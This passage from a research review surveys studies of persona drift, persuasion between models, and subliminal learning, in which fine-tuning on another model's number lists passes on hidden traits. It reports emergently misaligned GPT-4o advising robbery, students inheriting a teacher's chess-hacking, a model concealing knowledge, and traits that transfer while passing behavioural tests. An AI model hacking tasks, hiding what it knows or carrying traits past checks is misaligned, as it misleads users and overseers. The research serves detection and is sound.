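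No published experiment does all of this. The correction in the chakras conversation favours the role-play explanation, since one exchange undid much of the change. The stability of generic facts also favours it, but facts about sound in a vacuum are a poor test of whether a change of values has spread. Geng and colleagues provide some evidence against it. During two to ten rounds of one-sided persuasion, GPT-5 and Claude-4-Sonnet, which had no assigned characters, changed their stated positions early, while the actions they chose kept changing as the conversation went on. However, the actions concerned the same issues as the persuasion, so they don't show that the change was broad.

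### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, developed a way to measure how far a model has moved from its default persona. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a bard. For each role, a model answered 240 questions under five different system prompts, which gave 1,200 responses. A second language model discarded responses that did not express the role. The researchers then averaged the activations over the response tokens to get one vector per role, and did the same for responses without an assigned role. The Assistant Axis is a difference of means:

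axis = mean(default responses) − mean(role vectors)

A higher projection onto the axis means that the model is closer to its usual assistant persona and further from the other characters. Lu and colleagues also looked for the direction along which the roles differed most, and found that it closely resembled this axis. The roles fell in nearly the same order along that direction in all three models.

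Three other language models played users to test which conversations cause drift. Each target model had 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. The target models stayed near the assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The messages that pushed them furthest were demands to reflect on their own processes or describe what they experience, emotional disclosures, and requests to write in a particular voice.

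The content of the latest user message predicted much of the model's position on the axis in its next reply (*R*² between 0.53 and 0.77), but little of the change from the previous reply (*R*² of 0.10). Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends more on the latest message than on where the model was before. Earlier turns still matter, partly because they shape what the user says next. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's past behaviour tends to persist in a conversation, and that this persistence correlates strongly with how similar the model's successive internal states are. This is another reason to ask A the same neutral question after every transcript.

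Lu and colleagues also tested whether drift leads to harm. They created 2,750 opening turns by combining the 275 roles with ten harmless questions, and followed each with 440 harmful requests in separate runs. The further the first reply was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the model complied with a harmful request, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the default persona, and the demon role produced more harmful replies, so distance alone did not determine the outcome. The axis is therefore not a value direction. A could come to favour rules while remaining an ordinary assistant, and its projection on the axis might not change.

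The axis could still help to separate a value shift from a loss of the default persona. Lu and colleagues developed an intervention called activation capping:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(*h*·*v* − *τ*, 0)

In this formula, *h* is the activation, *v* is the axis scaled to length 1 and *τ* is a chosen minimum. The intervention raises any projection below *τ* to *τ* and leaves others unchanged. Capping several layers at once reduced harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of ability. A researcher could run the same debate with A's activations capped. If A still moved towards conformity, drift away from the assistant persona would be an unlikely explanation.

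*Where is the Mind?* reports two small experiments on how a persona lasts from one turn to the next. Both used Qwen 3 32B and a conversation that leads it to describe itself as conscious. In one, the researchers edited the stored results of attention at the model's own earlier tokens, moving them towards the assistant end of the axis and leaving the text unchanged. When asked "who are you?", the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten replies before the edit and a language model in all ten after it. The persona seems to persist partly through stored activations, in addition to what the model can infer from the transcript.

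In the other experiment, capping the activations only while Qwen wrote its own replies had almost no effect on readings at the user's tokens. The paper suggests that at those tokens the axis describes the user. If so, averaging readings over the whole debate would mix B's position with A's, and A would have to be tracked on its own tokens or with a neutral test question. Both results are preliminary.

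*Many Are My Names* (2026) built a similar direction, which it treats only as a measuring scale. It found that changing the strength of individual features related to narrative also moved the model between its assistant persona and role-play. The paper suggests that telling a story and playing a character may partly use the same mechanisms. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the weak effect of stories in Gemma 3, because Lampinen and colleagues asked their questions after the story had ended.

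### Mirroring, agreement and persuasion

The partners in nearly all of these experiments were scripts or language models instructed to act as users. None was a model trained towards different values, and a simulated partner may not stay in its role. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) measured a direction for the user role in simulated users during 100 conversations of 20 to 40 messages. The reading declined as the conversations went on, with all four prompts tested. A partner with trained values might hold its position for longer and so have more influence late in a debate, but these studies can't show whether it would.

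*White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI* found that a conversation partner's style has a large effect on a model. It covers 2,940 simulated conversations between Gemma 2 27B and users with contrasting styles, such as ironic and diplomatic. The researchers projected the model's activations onto the main directions along which personality traits vary, and found that the model took on the user's style without being told to. The effect sizes (Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations) were between 3.4 and 6.4, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large. The differences were statistically significant for 54–94% of conversation topics.

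When the user had no assigned personality, the topic category explained 53–64% of the variation in the readings. For example, creative writing and politics were at opposite ends of a scale from agreeable to antagonistic. A control conversation for A should therefore match the debate's tone as well as its topic. Otherwise, a stern partner could change A's readings through its manner alone. An automated judge and simple measures of the text also detected the change of style, so the activations again agreed with the output.

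Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, studied a setup closer to an exchange between A and B. They gave two copies of a model opposing personas and had them discuss a choice between two options for ten rounds. They tested Ministral, Qwen and Gemma models on five sets of questions, with topics including managers' dilemmas and the pursuit of wealth. At the token where a model stated its decision, they used a linear classifier to measure how strongly the model's activations indicated agreement with its partner.

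In single conversations, this reading was very unstable, switching between rising and falling at 54–71% of turns, depending on the model and dataset. A series of unrelated random numbers would switch direction at about two-thirds of its interior points. One debate between A and B would therefore be very weak evidence of whether A was gradually moving toward B's view.

Averages over many conversations were more orderly. The researchers modelled the share of pairs in agreement after *t* turns as

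*p*(*t*) = *π*(1 − *λ*ᵗ), where *π* = *b* / (*a* + *b*) and *λ* = 1 − *a* − *b*

Here *b* is the chance that a disagreeing pair agrees on the next turn, and *a* is the chance that an agreeing pair stops agreeing. If *b* is 0.2 and *a* is 0.05, agreement rises from 20% after one turn to 35% after two and about 75% after ten. Agreement can keep rising even if the partner doesn't become more persuasive. This model of agreement had an average error of 7.1 percentage points, compared with 12.2 for a constant rate.

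This curve fit the average internal reading better than a flat line did in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The readings also lagged behind the models' stated decisions. After a model switched to its partner's side, its readings still differed from those in conversations where both sides had agreed from the start, and the gap shrank over the next few turns. This could mean that models state their agreement before they fully represent it. But only the first group of conversations contained an earlier disagreement, and that difference in the transcripts could explain some of the gap. Either way, a reading taken immediately after A concedes may differ from one taken three turns later.

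Probes can also help find when a concession happens. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained a probe on about 100 successful and 100 failed persuasion attempts written by GPT-4o, then applied it after each turn of other dialogues. In conversations where one person asked another to donate to charity, the probe predicted the outcome best around the midpoint, when people usually said whether they would give. In dialogues between language models, it predicted the outcome best in the last one or two turns, where the decision came in those scripts.

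In one failed attempt, the probe's estimate of success dropped sharply when the person refused, then rose again when the two exchanged friendly goodbyes. A related probe for agreeableness apparently treated a request for more information as resistance. Both errors would matter in a polite debate, where A might thank B for a good argument without accepting it.

The activations came from Llama 3.2 3B, which read the finished dialogues but took no part in them. The probe therefore detected signs of persuasion in the text and did not measure anything inside the party being persuaded. To find the turn at which A is persuaded, a researcher would have to read A's own activations and train the probe on cases where A's later choices changed.

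## Changes left by training on another model's outputs

Fine-tuning model A on model B's writing changes A's weights, so the influence outlasts any conversation. Subliminal learning, in which a trait passes through unrelated text, is more surprising than A coming to favour rules after training on essays that favour them. It also gives researchers an unusually clean test of internal measures, because the receiving model can't be repeating opinions it has read.

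### A preference carried by numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered subliminal learning in 2025. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls, asked it to continue lists of random numbers, and discarded every reply that contained anything other than numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal much more often than before.

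Blank and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a preference for cats and 10,000 lists. The share of answers naming a cat rose from 2.0% to an average of 67.7% over six runs (95% confidence interval 49.0–86.4%).

Numbers can carry a preference for cats because the instruction shifts the teacher's activations even while it writes numbers, slightly changing which ones it picks. Blank and colleagues tested this by adding the instruction's average effect to the original model's activations, without giving the model the instruction. The model became better at predicting the teacher's numbers, closing about 32% of the gap to a model that had the instruction in its context. A student can therefore fit the numbers better by shifting its own activations in the same direction, which also gives it the preference.

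### The teacher vector and the student vector

To test this account, Blank and colleagues computed two average shifts in the residual stream:

*v*(teacher) = mean[*h*(original | trait instruction, *x*) − *h*(original | neutral instruction, *x*)]

*v*(student) = mean[*h*(student | neutral instruction, *x*) − *h*(original | neutral instruction, *x*)]

Here *x* is a request for numbers, and *h* is the activation at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The teacher vector captures the effect of the instruction on a model with fixed weights. The student vector captures the effect of fine-tuning when the text stays the same. Empirical activation similarity (EAS) compares the two during training:

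EAS(*n*) = cos(*v*(teacher), *Δh*(*n*))

*Δh*(*n*) is the student's average shift after *n* training steps, so at the end of training it equals the student vector. The researchers averaged the cosine over all layers. Because EAS is a cosine, it doesn't measure how far the student moved. If the teacher vector were (3, 0) and the student had moved by (0.4, 0.3), EAS would be 0.8, even though the student had moved a sixth as far as the teacher.

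EAS rose steadily during the first 1,000 steps for every trait. For control students, trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral instruction, EAS stayed at about 0.1. That is higher than the usual value for two random directions, so training on any model-written numbers seems to move a student slightly towards the teacher vector. Without this control, that movement would have looked like an effect of the trait.

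The teacher vectors for different traits also overlap because they all come from requests for numbers. After Blank and colleagues subtracted the part common to all traits, each student vector still resembled its own teacher's vector, but its similarity to other teachers' vectors was typically near 0. A study of values needs the same subtraction, for the same reason Abootorabi and colleagues used it on Schwartz's values.

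### Testing whether the vector causes the preference

Two vectors can point the same way without either one producing the behaviour. Blank and colleagues therefore intervened on both the teacher and the student:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Add the student vector to the original model, without fine-tuning | The model expresses the trait much more often |
| Return the student's activations along the student vector to their original level | More than half of the effect disappears |
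| Steer the teacher with the teacher vector instead of instructing it | Its student still acquires the trait |
| Keep the instruction but remove the teacher vector while the teacher writes | Its student acquires almost none of the trait |

The second intervention uses the formula

*h*′ = *h*(student) + [(*h*(original) − *h*(student))·*v̂*] *v̂*

where *v̂* is the student vector scaled to length 1. It undoes fine-tuning along one direction and leaves every other change in place. Ablation, by contrast, might produce activations that the model never has in normal use. Blank and colleagues conclude that a single vector explains most of subliminal learning but not all of it, since adding the vector did not fully reproduce the preference for cats in Qwen and undoing it did not fully remove it.

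In one variant, which is closer to the case of a differently trained partner, the researchers gave the teacher its preference for cats by fine-tuning it on 400 questions and answers. Its students named a cat in only 19.2% of answers, even after nine passes through the data. Adding the student vector to the original model produced 58% of that preference, and removing it from the student eliminated over 80%. The single-vector account also held when the teachers wrote code or paraphrased ordinary instructions instead of generating numbers.

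### Vectors learned without a visible trait

Blank and colleagues then chose a vector themselves and added it to the teacher's activations while the teacher wrote numbers. When the student learns such a vector, they call it steering vector distillation. Some vectors had a clear meaning, such as happiness or talking like a pirate. Two others, for baby talk and Gen-Z slang, seldom produced the intended style even in the teacher. The rest were random directions or randomly chosen features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many candidate features.

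The students learned every vector, including random ones. EAS passed 0.5 within the first 1,000 steps, and the students became better at predicting text from the steered teacher. But a student showed the trait in its behaviour only when the vector could produce it clearly in the teacher.

This is direct evidence of latent transfer, meaning an influence of one model on another that shows in activations but not in the behaviour tested. It is not evidence of hidden values, because the vectors that left the student's behaviour unchanged had also had little effect on the teacher's, and a random direction does not represent a preference. If A's activations move towards B's, A may have copied something unrelated to B's values.

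### Which traits transfer

Since students learn the vector anyway, Blank and colleagues expected a trait to transfer when its vector steered well. They tested 16 animals in each of three models. In Qwen, steering success correlated with the student's later preference at 0.75. Steering never worked for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of these preferences transferred. Peacocks were a partial exception, because steering worked well but the preference appeared only after ten passes through the data instead of two.

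Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, later transferred preferences for rabbits and frogs to the same Qwen model using rank-1 LoRA and a carefully chosen learning rate. They counted mentions of the animal in answers to everyday questions, whereas Blank and colleagues asked for a favourite animal, so the results are not strictly comparable. Still, a trait can evidently transfer even when its vector fails to steer the model.

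How strongly the teacher expresses a preference is a simpler predictor of transfer than steering success, and may work as well. In small Pythia models, Tang and colleagues found that steering success no longer predicted transfer once they accounted for the strength of the expressed preference. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities, though, teachers with similar preferences could transfer very different amounts. Moving the statements of preference from the end of the teacher's own training documents to the beginning left the teacher about as biased but substantially reduced how much of the preference its students acquired. Measuring B's values would therefore not be enough to predict its effect on A.

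A single steering vector can only partly reproduce some traits. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters and fine-tuned students on its answers to unrelated instructions. The best student's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, while steering with the best single-layer vector reached 48.8%. On counts higher than any in the teacher's training, the student's accuracy was 11.1% and the steered model's was 0%.

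Another of their teachers answered in French only when a prompt contained a female name. Its students, trained on number sequences, answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with female names and to none with male names. A value that A expressed only in certain situations could be equally hard to detect, because averaging activations over many questions would dilute it.

Their chess experiment tested something closer to a disposition that people would care about. The researchers steered a teacher to cheat in a game that a model could win only by hacking. Students trained on its number sequences tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers did so in at most 7.3%. Cheating at chess is one narrow behaviour, so the result doesn't establish that a general priority such as autonomy over conformity would transfer in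 the same way.

### Topic or preference

Nearly all of these teachers favoured the trait in question. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, also used teachers instructed to hate it. They trained copies of Qwen3-VL, a model that processes both images and text, on the teachers' number sequences and measured their activations for unrelated pictures. These activations moved towards those for pictures of the trait by about the same amount whether the teacher had been told to love the trait, hate it or just think about it.

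The students' text answers were less uniform. Students whose teacher hated cats named a cat as an animal they loved 39% of the time, nearly as often as students of a cat-loving teacher (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). The teacher's attitude mattered much more for the colour crimson, which was named as a favourite in 3% of answers from students of a crimson-hating teacher and 65% from students of a crimson-loving one.

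The result for pictures follows from how Amjith and colleagues found the direction. They subtracted the average activation for other pictures of the same kind from the average for pictures of the trait, so the direction measured the topic and could not have detected an attitude even if the student had acquired one. An autonomy probe trained on unrelated negative examples would have the same weakness after fine-tuning as it has during a debate.

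### The alignment score, layer by layer

Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, gave their teachers a bias through a steering vector that they had trained to make a chosen phrase more likely. Some phrases were names of animals. Others were whole sentences, including "You should never trust experts or authority figures", which is closer to a value. The teachers wrote number sequences while steered, and the researchers fine-tuned students on 10,000 of these. For each layer *ℓ*, they then calculated an alignment score:

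*s*(*ℓ*) = cos(mean[*h*(fine-tuned) − *h*(original)], *v*)

The researchers took the activations at the last token of each prompt. The vector *v* is the one that steered the teacher. Unlike EAS, the score keeps the layers separate, so it can show which layers changed. When the researchers steered the teacher starting from a later layer, the student's highest score also moved to later layers.

They also subtracted the vector from the teacher's activations, and the student's score generally became negative. If fine-tuning on numbers from a steered teacher always moved a model in the same direction, adding and subtracting the vector would have given scores of the same sign, so the reversal is good evidence that the student learned the particular vector. A study of values could run a similar check by fine-tuning one copy of A on text from a partner that favours autonomy and another on text from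 a partner that favours conformity. The reversal might be less clean there, because subtracting a vector reverses everything it encodes, whereas a partner trained to oppose autonomy still has to represent autonomy, much as a teacher that hates cats has to represent cats.

Alignment was about as strong for the sentences as for the animals, and also strong on unrelated questions such as how to defrost a freezer. Yet the students gave the sentences a low probability. Morgulis and Hewitt suggest that the students' earlier training, including safety training, suppresses the bias. Their explanation is plausible, but they measured only the probability of the exact wording. A student could have become more suspicious of experts without being likely to say so in those words.

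### How much depends on the training settings

Blank and colleagues found no subliminal transfer in any of three models when they fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA. Students of steered teachers still learned the steering vector under full fine-tuning, but more weakly and less consistently than with LoRA, with EAS above 0.3.

Transfer also depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. It occurred with Adam, which divides each weight's update by the size of that weight's recent gradients, but not with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), apparently because a few weights with very large gradients outweighed the weak signal along the teacher vector.

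Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and absent under full fine-tuning, though they did get transfer with SGD. Feng and colleagues traced much of this disagreement to learning rates and the amount of data. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred best. With 25,800 lists, a rank-1 student named a cat 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned student 3%. With 500,000 different lists, transfer was strong at every rank and under full fine-tuning.

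SGD also worked with 100,000 different lists, but not with 10,000 lists repeated for the same number of steps. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with little data and many free weights can memorise the lists, whereas limiting the weights or using more varied data favours a simple change that fits all the lists. For these traits, the simple change seems to include the preference. A small experiment that finds no transfer is therefore only weak evidence that there would be none if A were trained on hundreds of thousands of B's outputs, the scale at which developers distilled the DeepSeek models that Tsatsos studied.

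The measured change can also depend on the system prompt used in the test. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt, which gives the model's name and maker. At LoRA rank 32, the student named a wolf 50.4% of the time with that prompt and 12.9% with an empty one, against a baseline of 8.9%. For cats and eagles, switching on the LoRA matrices only at the tokens for "Qwen" recovered most of the effect. A behavioural test with a different system prompt would have missed most of the transfer, and a probe applied under that prompt might well have missed it too. Researchers should therefore test A under the system prompt used in its fine-tuning as well as under others.

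### Partners with and without a shared base

The largest limit is the need for related models. Blank and colleagues measured how often students named a cat before and after training on lists from a cat-loving teacher:

| Teacher | Student | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | 1.4% | 2.1% |
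| Qwen2.5-7B | OLMo-3-7B | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 1.2% |

Even models of different sizes from one family failed to pass on the preference. Blank and colleagues attribute this to differences between models in how a steering vector affects unrelated text. Steering Qwen with its own trait vectors made it better at predicting numbers from a Qwen teacher with the same trait, while steering OLMo with its own vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. But two differently trained versions of OLMo, one for following instructions and one for extended reasoning, each became better at predicting the other's numbers when steered. This suggests A and B could influence each other subliminally if they shared a base model, although the experiment measured only prediction and did not train either version on the other's text.

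Transfer is usually weak, but possible, when the teacher and student don't share a base model. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama model on a million lists from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Llama model then named a cat in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000, while a Qwen student trained on the same data did so in 57–80%. Tang and colleagues tested many pairs of small Pythia models and counted the students whose preference exceeded that of every control. When teacher and student started from the same model, 97% of students met this criterion, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When the two differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% met it, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

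The separation is less clear in on-policy distillation, in which the student generates the text and learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The student can learn directly from these probabilities that "bear" is a likely next token for the teacher, even if the word never appears in the text. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing animal names from the comparison eliminated almost all transfer from a small Pythia model to a larger one.

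Ordinary prose can also carry a preference across model families through its content. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher that favours Catholicism, for example, answers everyday instructions, and a filter removes the answers that reveal the preference. Feng and colleagues found that about one in 200 of the remaining answers still contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". When they used a stricter filter, rank-1 students named Catholicism about half as often.

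If A and B share a base model, B's writing might affect A's values even when it is about something else, so checking the text is not enough. If they have different base models, B's writing probably affects A's values mainly through what it says or hints at, which researchers can at least partly filter. Essays that argue for conformity could still shift A's values when the base models differ.

### Searching for an unknown direction

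In both studies, the researchers knew which direction to look for in the student, an advantage that an investigator of A might lack. Blank and colleagues wrote the teacher's instruction, so they could compute its vector. Morgulis and Hewitt trained the steering vector themselves.

If B came from an unknown source, an investigator might have only A's old and new weights and a sample of B's text. The investigator could still compute the student vector, which is the average difference between the two versions of A, but would have no teacher vector to compare it with. With access to B, and if the models shared a base, the investigator could use B's average difference from that base as the teacher vector. This difference would contain everything B had learned, including its tone and formatting.

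Without B, the investigator could project A's change onto a list of value directions prepared in advance. With 20 directions and the usual 5% significance threshold, about one would appear to have changed by chance even if none had, and the investigator would miss a change in any value not on the list.

Morgulis and Hewitt tried to recover the direction from the text. They froze the original model and trained a single new vector to help it predict the steered teacher's numbers. For the sentence about distrusting experts, the cosine similarity between the recovered vector and the true one was between 0.33 and 0.77 in four models. But the method relied on the teacher being steered with one fixed vector across a band of layers. It failed in preliminary tests with instructed teachers, and it is unlikely to work better with an unknown partner trained in the ordinary way.

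Amjith and colleagues had more success with the student's weights. Their "weight lens" gives each candidate word *w* a score:

score(*w*) = Σ ‖*d*(*w*)ᵀ*ΔW*‖²

*d*(*w*) is the word's direction in the original model, *ΔW* is the change to a weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, and Σ sums over all such matrices. A high score means that fine-tuning made the model write more strongly along that word's direction, with either sign. Among 12,688 English words, the student's trait ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all 30. The lens needs no access to the teacher or the training data, so an investigator could apply it to A without knowing anything about B. However, it needs a list of candidate words. The traits tested were also concrete, such as animals and colours, and the students learned them from uniform lists of numbers. Nobody has tested whether "autonomy"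 or "conformity" would rank highly after fine-tuning on varied prose.

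## Whether internal measures reveal transfer that behaviour misses

Some students in the distillation experiments learned steering vectors without showing any visible trait, but that alone doesn't make probes worth using to find out whether model A has moved towards model B's values. The case for them needs four premises:

1. Contact with B can leave a trace in A's activations that doesn't show in the behaviour tested.
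2. The probe's reading reflects that trace and not something that merely accompanies it.
3. The trace would affect A's behaviour in some situation that nobody tested.
4. A better behavioural test would not have found the change as cheaply.

Much of the evidence comes from two studies, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) and *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026). Both concern facts rather than values, and neither involves a partner model trained towards different values. They can show what internal measures can do, but not that a value has moved from one model to another.

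### Internal change before visible change

The best example of a hidden trace comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered this when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with incorrect advice. After training on wrong answers about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

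Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 that became most active after the harmful training and steered the model with each. The most effective one, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed them.

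The researchers then varied the share of bad examples in a training set of 6,000. With only 5% bad examples, the feature became substantially more active, but the model still scored 0% on a 44-prompt misalignment test. Visible misalignment appeared at 25% for health advice and at 75% for code. GPT-4o itself had written the bad examples on instruction, so one model's output influenced another model, and the behavioural test did not detect this influence at 5%.

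However, Wang and colleagues had found the feature by studying models that were already visibly misaligned, so they knew what to look for. To do the same for A, researchers would find a direction in models whose preference for autonomy had clearly changed, and then apply it to A.

Information can also stay hidden because a model has learned to withhold it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model that refused to reveal its guess about a user's gender, although its activations contained strong signals for "female" as it refused. This supports the first premise, but contact with B would not normally train A to conceal anything.

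### Similar behaviour with different internal changes

A probe can also be useful when behaviour does change, if it separates changes that produce similar behaviour. Sturgeon and colleagues tested this by having Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play 15 characters, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that the person would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and 120 on similar topics that the person would have rejected. Since both sets are false, a difference in results between them reflects the character's views rather than a general confusion about facts.

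The researchers induced the characters in four ways:

- **Prompting:** a system prompt described the person's identity, era and knowledge.
- **Examples in context:** up to 32 questions and answers gave biographical facts without naming the person.
- **Persona fine-tuning:** the model trained on 300 answers written in character.
- **Character training:** the model learned to prefer answers that fitted a written account of the character's outlook over its own ordinary answers, and then trained on the character's descriptions of itself.

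For comparison, they also fine-tuned models on bad medical advice to produce emergent misalignment.

The researchers measured internal change with truth probes trained on 800 true and 800 false statements. They calibrated the readings so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. The "lift" is the rise in the reading for false statements after training, so a lift of 0.28 means the reading moved 28% of the way from false to true. When training had changed the model's weights, they trained a new probe on it, because training can rotate the truth direction.

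They tested behaviour by inserting a false claim as the model's own earlier reply and then asking, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A second language model judged whether the tested model stood by the claim. In a separate test, it judged whether the answer to a related question relied on the claim. The results for Llama were:

| Training | Probe lift | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
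|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Character training and emergent misalignment led to similar rates of defending false claims, but the lift was more than twice as large with emergent misalignment. In Qwen, the rates were even closer (41.6% with character training and 43% with emergent misalignment), and the lifts were +0.089 and +0.15. Challenging the models' claims would not, on its own, have revealed the difference in lift.

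The figures are not strictly comparable, though. The +0.28 lift covers only denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible, while the 56% covers 13 categories of false claim. The paper's +0.124 is the gap between believed and rejected statements at layer 30, whereas the figure for emergent misalignment is a simple rise at layer 56, where the gap after character training was +0.201. The internal difference between the two kinds of training may therefore be smaller than it appears in the table.

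The contrast with persona fine-tuning is clearer. After persona fine-tuning, Llama identified itself as the character in 98.4% of answers to questions about identity, but it usually withdrew the character's false beliefs when challenged, often while staying in character. The amount of training doesn't explain the contrast, which remained when two models were trained with the same settings on 7,049 examples each. The model trained to sound like the mathematician Ada Lovelace had a lift of +0.17 and defended 3.3% of false claims, while the emergently misaligned model had a lift of +0.44 and defended 45.8%.

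Prompting also produced convincing characters, with Llama adopting the assigned identity in every test answer. But the probe's readings dropped for all kinds of statements, including plain truths. They dropped less for falsehoods that the character would have believed than for other statements. A debate could likewise move all of A's readings together, which is another reason to compare paired answers rather than rely on the reading for one side.

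### Whether the probe measured truth

Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe might detect how coherent or likely a statement is instead of whether the model represents it as true. They ruled out the possibility that it detects what the character would say by training another probe to separate the believed falsehoods from the rejected ones. That probe's direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction (a cosine of −0.003).

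After persona fine-tuning, the readings were also weakly correlated with behaviour (0.21). Models defended about 7% of statements whose reading was one standard deviation below the average and 27% of those one standard deviation above it. Using the change in each statement's reading instead of its level still gave a correlation of 0.15, which makes it less likely that the relation came only from some statements being more plausible than others.

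In emergently misaligned models, the relation disappeared within categories of statements. When challenged, those models also stood by false claims about ordinary facts, for which Llama's lift was only +0.01. Sturgeon and colleagues interpret this as a general tendency to stick to claims the models have already made. If so, the challenge test partly measures that tendency, and the probe correctly does not register it as a change in what the model represents as true.

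A similar check would help with an autonomy probe. If the probe's reading reflects A's priorities, A's choices should move most towards rules on the questions where the reading falls most.

### The four combinations

Behaviour and activations can each change or stay roughly the same. The published results include an example of every combination:

| Internal measure | Behaviour tested | Example |
|---|---|---|
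| Changed | Changed | Llama with emergent misalignment: lift of +0.28, 56% of false claims defended |
| Changed | Unchanged | GPT-4o with 5% bad training examples: more active toxic persona feature, misalignment score of 0% |
| Little change | Changed | Llama after persona fine-tuning: lift of +0.05, in character in 98.4% of identity answers |
| Little change | Little change | Llama after 4,000 Ada Lovelace examples: lift of −0.03, 1.7% of false claims defended |

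Only the GPT-4o example is latent transfer. Whether a model shows "little change" also depends on the measure. Persona fine-tuning must have changed Llama's activations, because it changed how the model speaks, but a truth probe measures only one direction in them. The Ada Lovelace model still reasoned from false claims in 31.7% of cases, so a different behavioural test might have put that model in another row.

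### Agents that yield but keep their premise

Ni and Zou studied a case closer to a debate, in which an agent gives up a correct answer because its peers disagree. They first tried to read the agent's preferred multiple-choice letter from its activations at the point where it stated an answer. To check this method, they had a coordinator tell the agent which letter to report regardless of its own choice, so they knew that the stated and preferred letters differed. The readout ranked the preferred letter first in 0 of 1,000 cases.

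In the main result, the same readout ranked the original letter first only about 6% of the time among agents that had yielded to their peers. Without the positive control, this would have looked like evidence that the peers had persuaded the agents.

Ni and Zou then looked for an unstated premise. They used two-hop facts, such as "The capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is Madrid", which a model has to complete by first working out the country. They call this country, here Spain, the bridge. The agent first answered alone. Scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and a moderator asked the agent to answer again. Neither "Spain" nor "Italy" appeared in the transcript, so a signal for "Spain" could not come from repeated wording.

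To detect the bridge, they used the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It estimates which words an activation tends to make a model say, either immediately or later. The lens first computes how a small change in an activation *h* at layer *ℓ* affects the final layer, and averages this over many positions and about 1,000 texts:

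*J*(*ℓ*) = mean of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*ℓ*, *t*), for *t*′ ≥ *t*

Here *t* is the position of the changed activation and *t*′ is the same or a later position. Multiplying *h* by the matrix *J*(*ℓ*) translates it into the terms of the final layer. The model's own output step then gives every token a score:

scores = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*(*ℓ*)*h*))

*W* is the matrix that turns final activations into token scores, norm rescales the vector, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The logit lens, an older method, leaves out *J*(*ℓ*) and so assumes that all layers use the same coordinates.

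Ni and Zou recorded how often the bridge was among the top 100 tokens and subtracted the corresponding figure for an unrelated control entity. Suppose "Spain" is in the top 100 at six of eight layers and the control country at one. The reading is then 6/8 − 1/8, or about 0.63. The table gives the average readings for agents that gave in to three peers, both with their first answer visible in the transcript and with it hidden:

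| Model | Gave in, answer visible | Bridge reading | Gave in, answer hidden | Bridge reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
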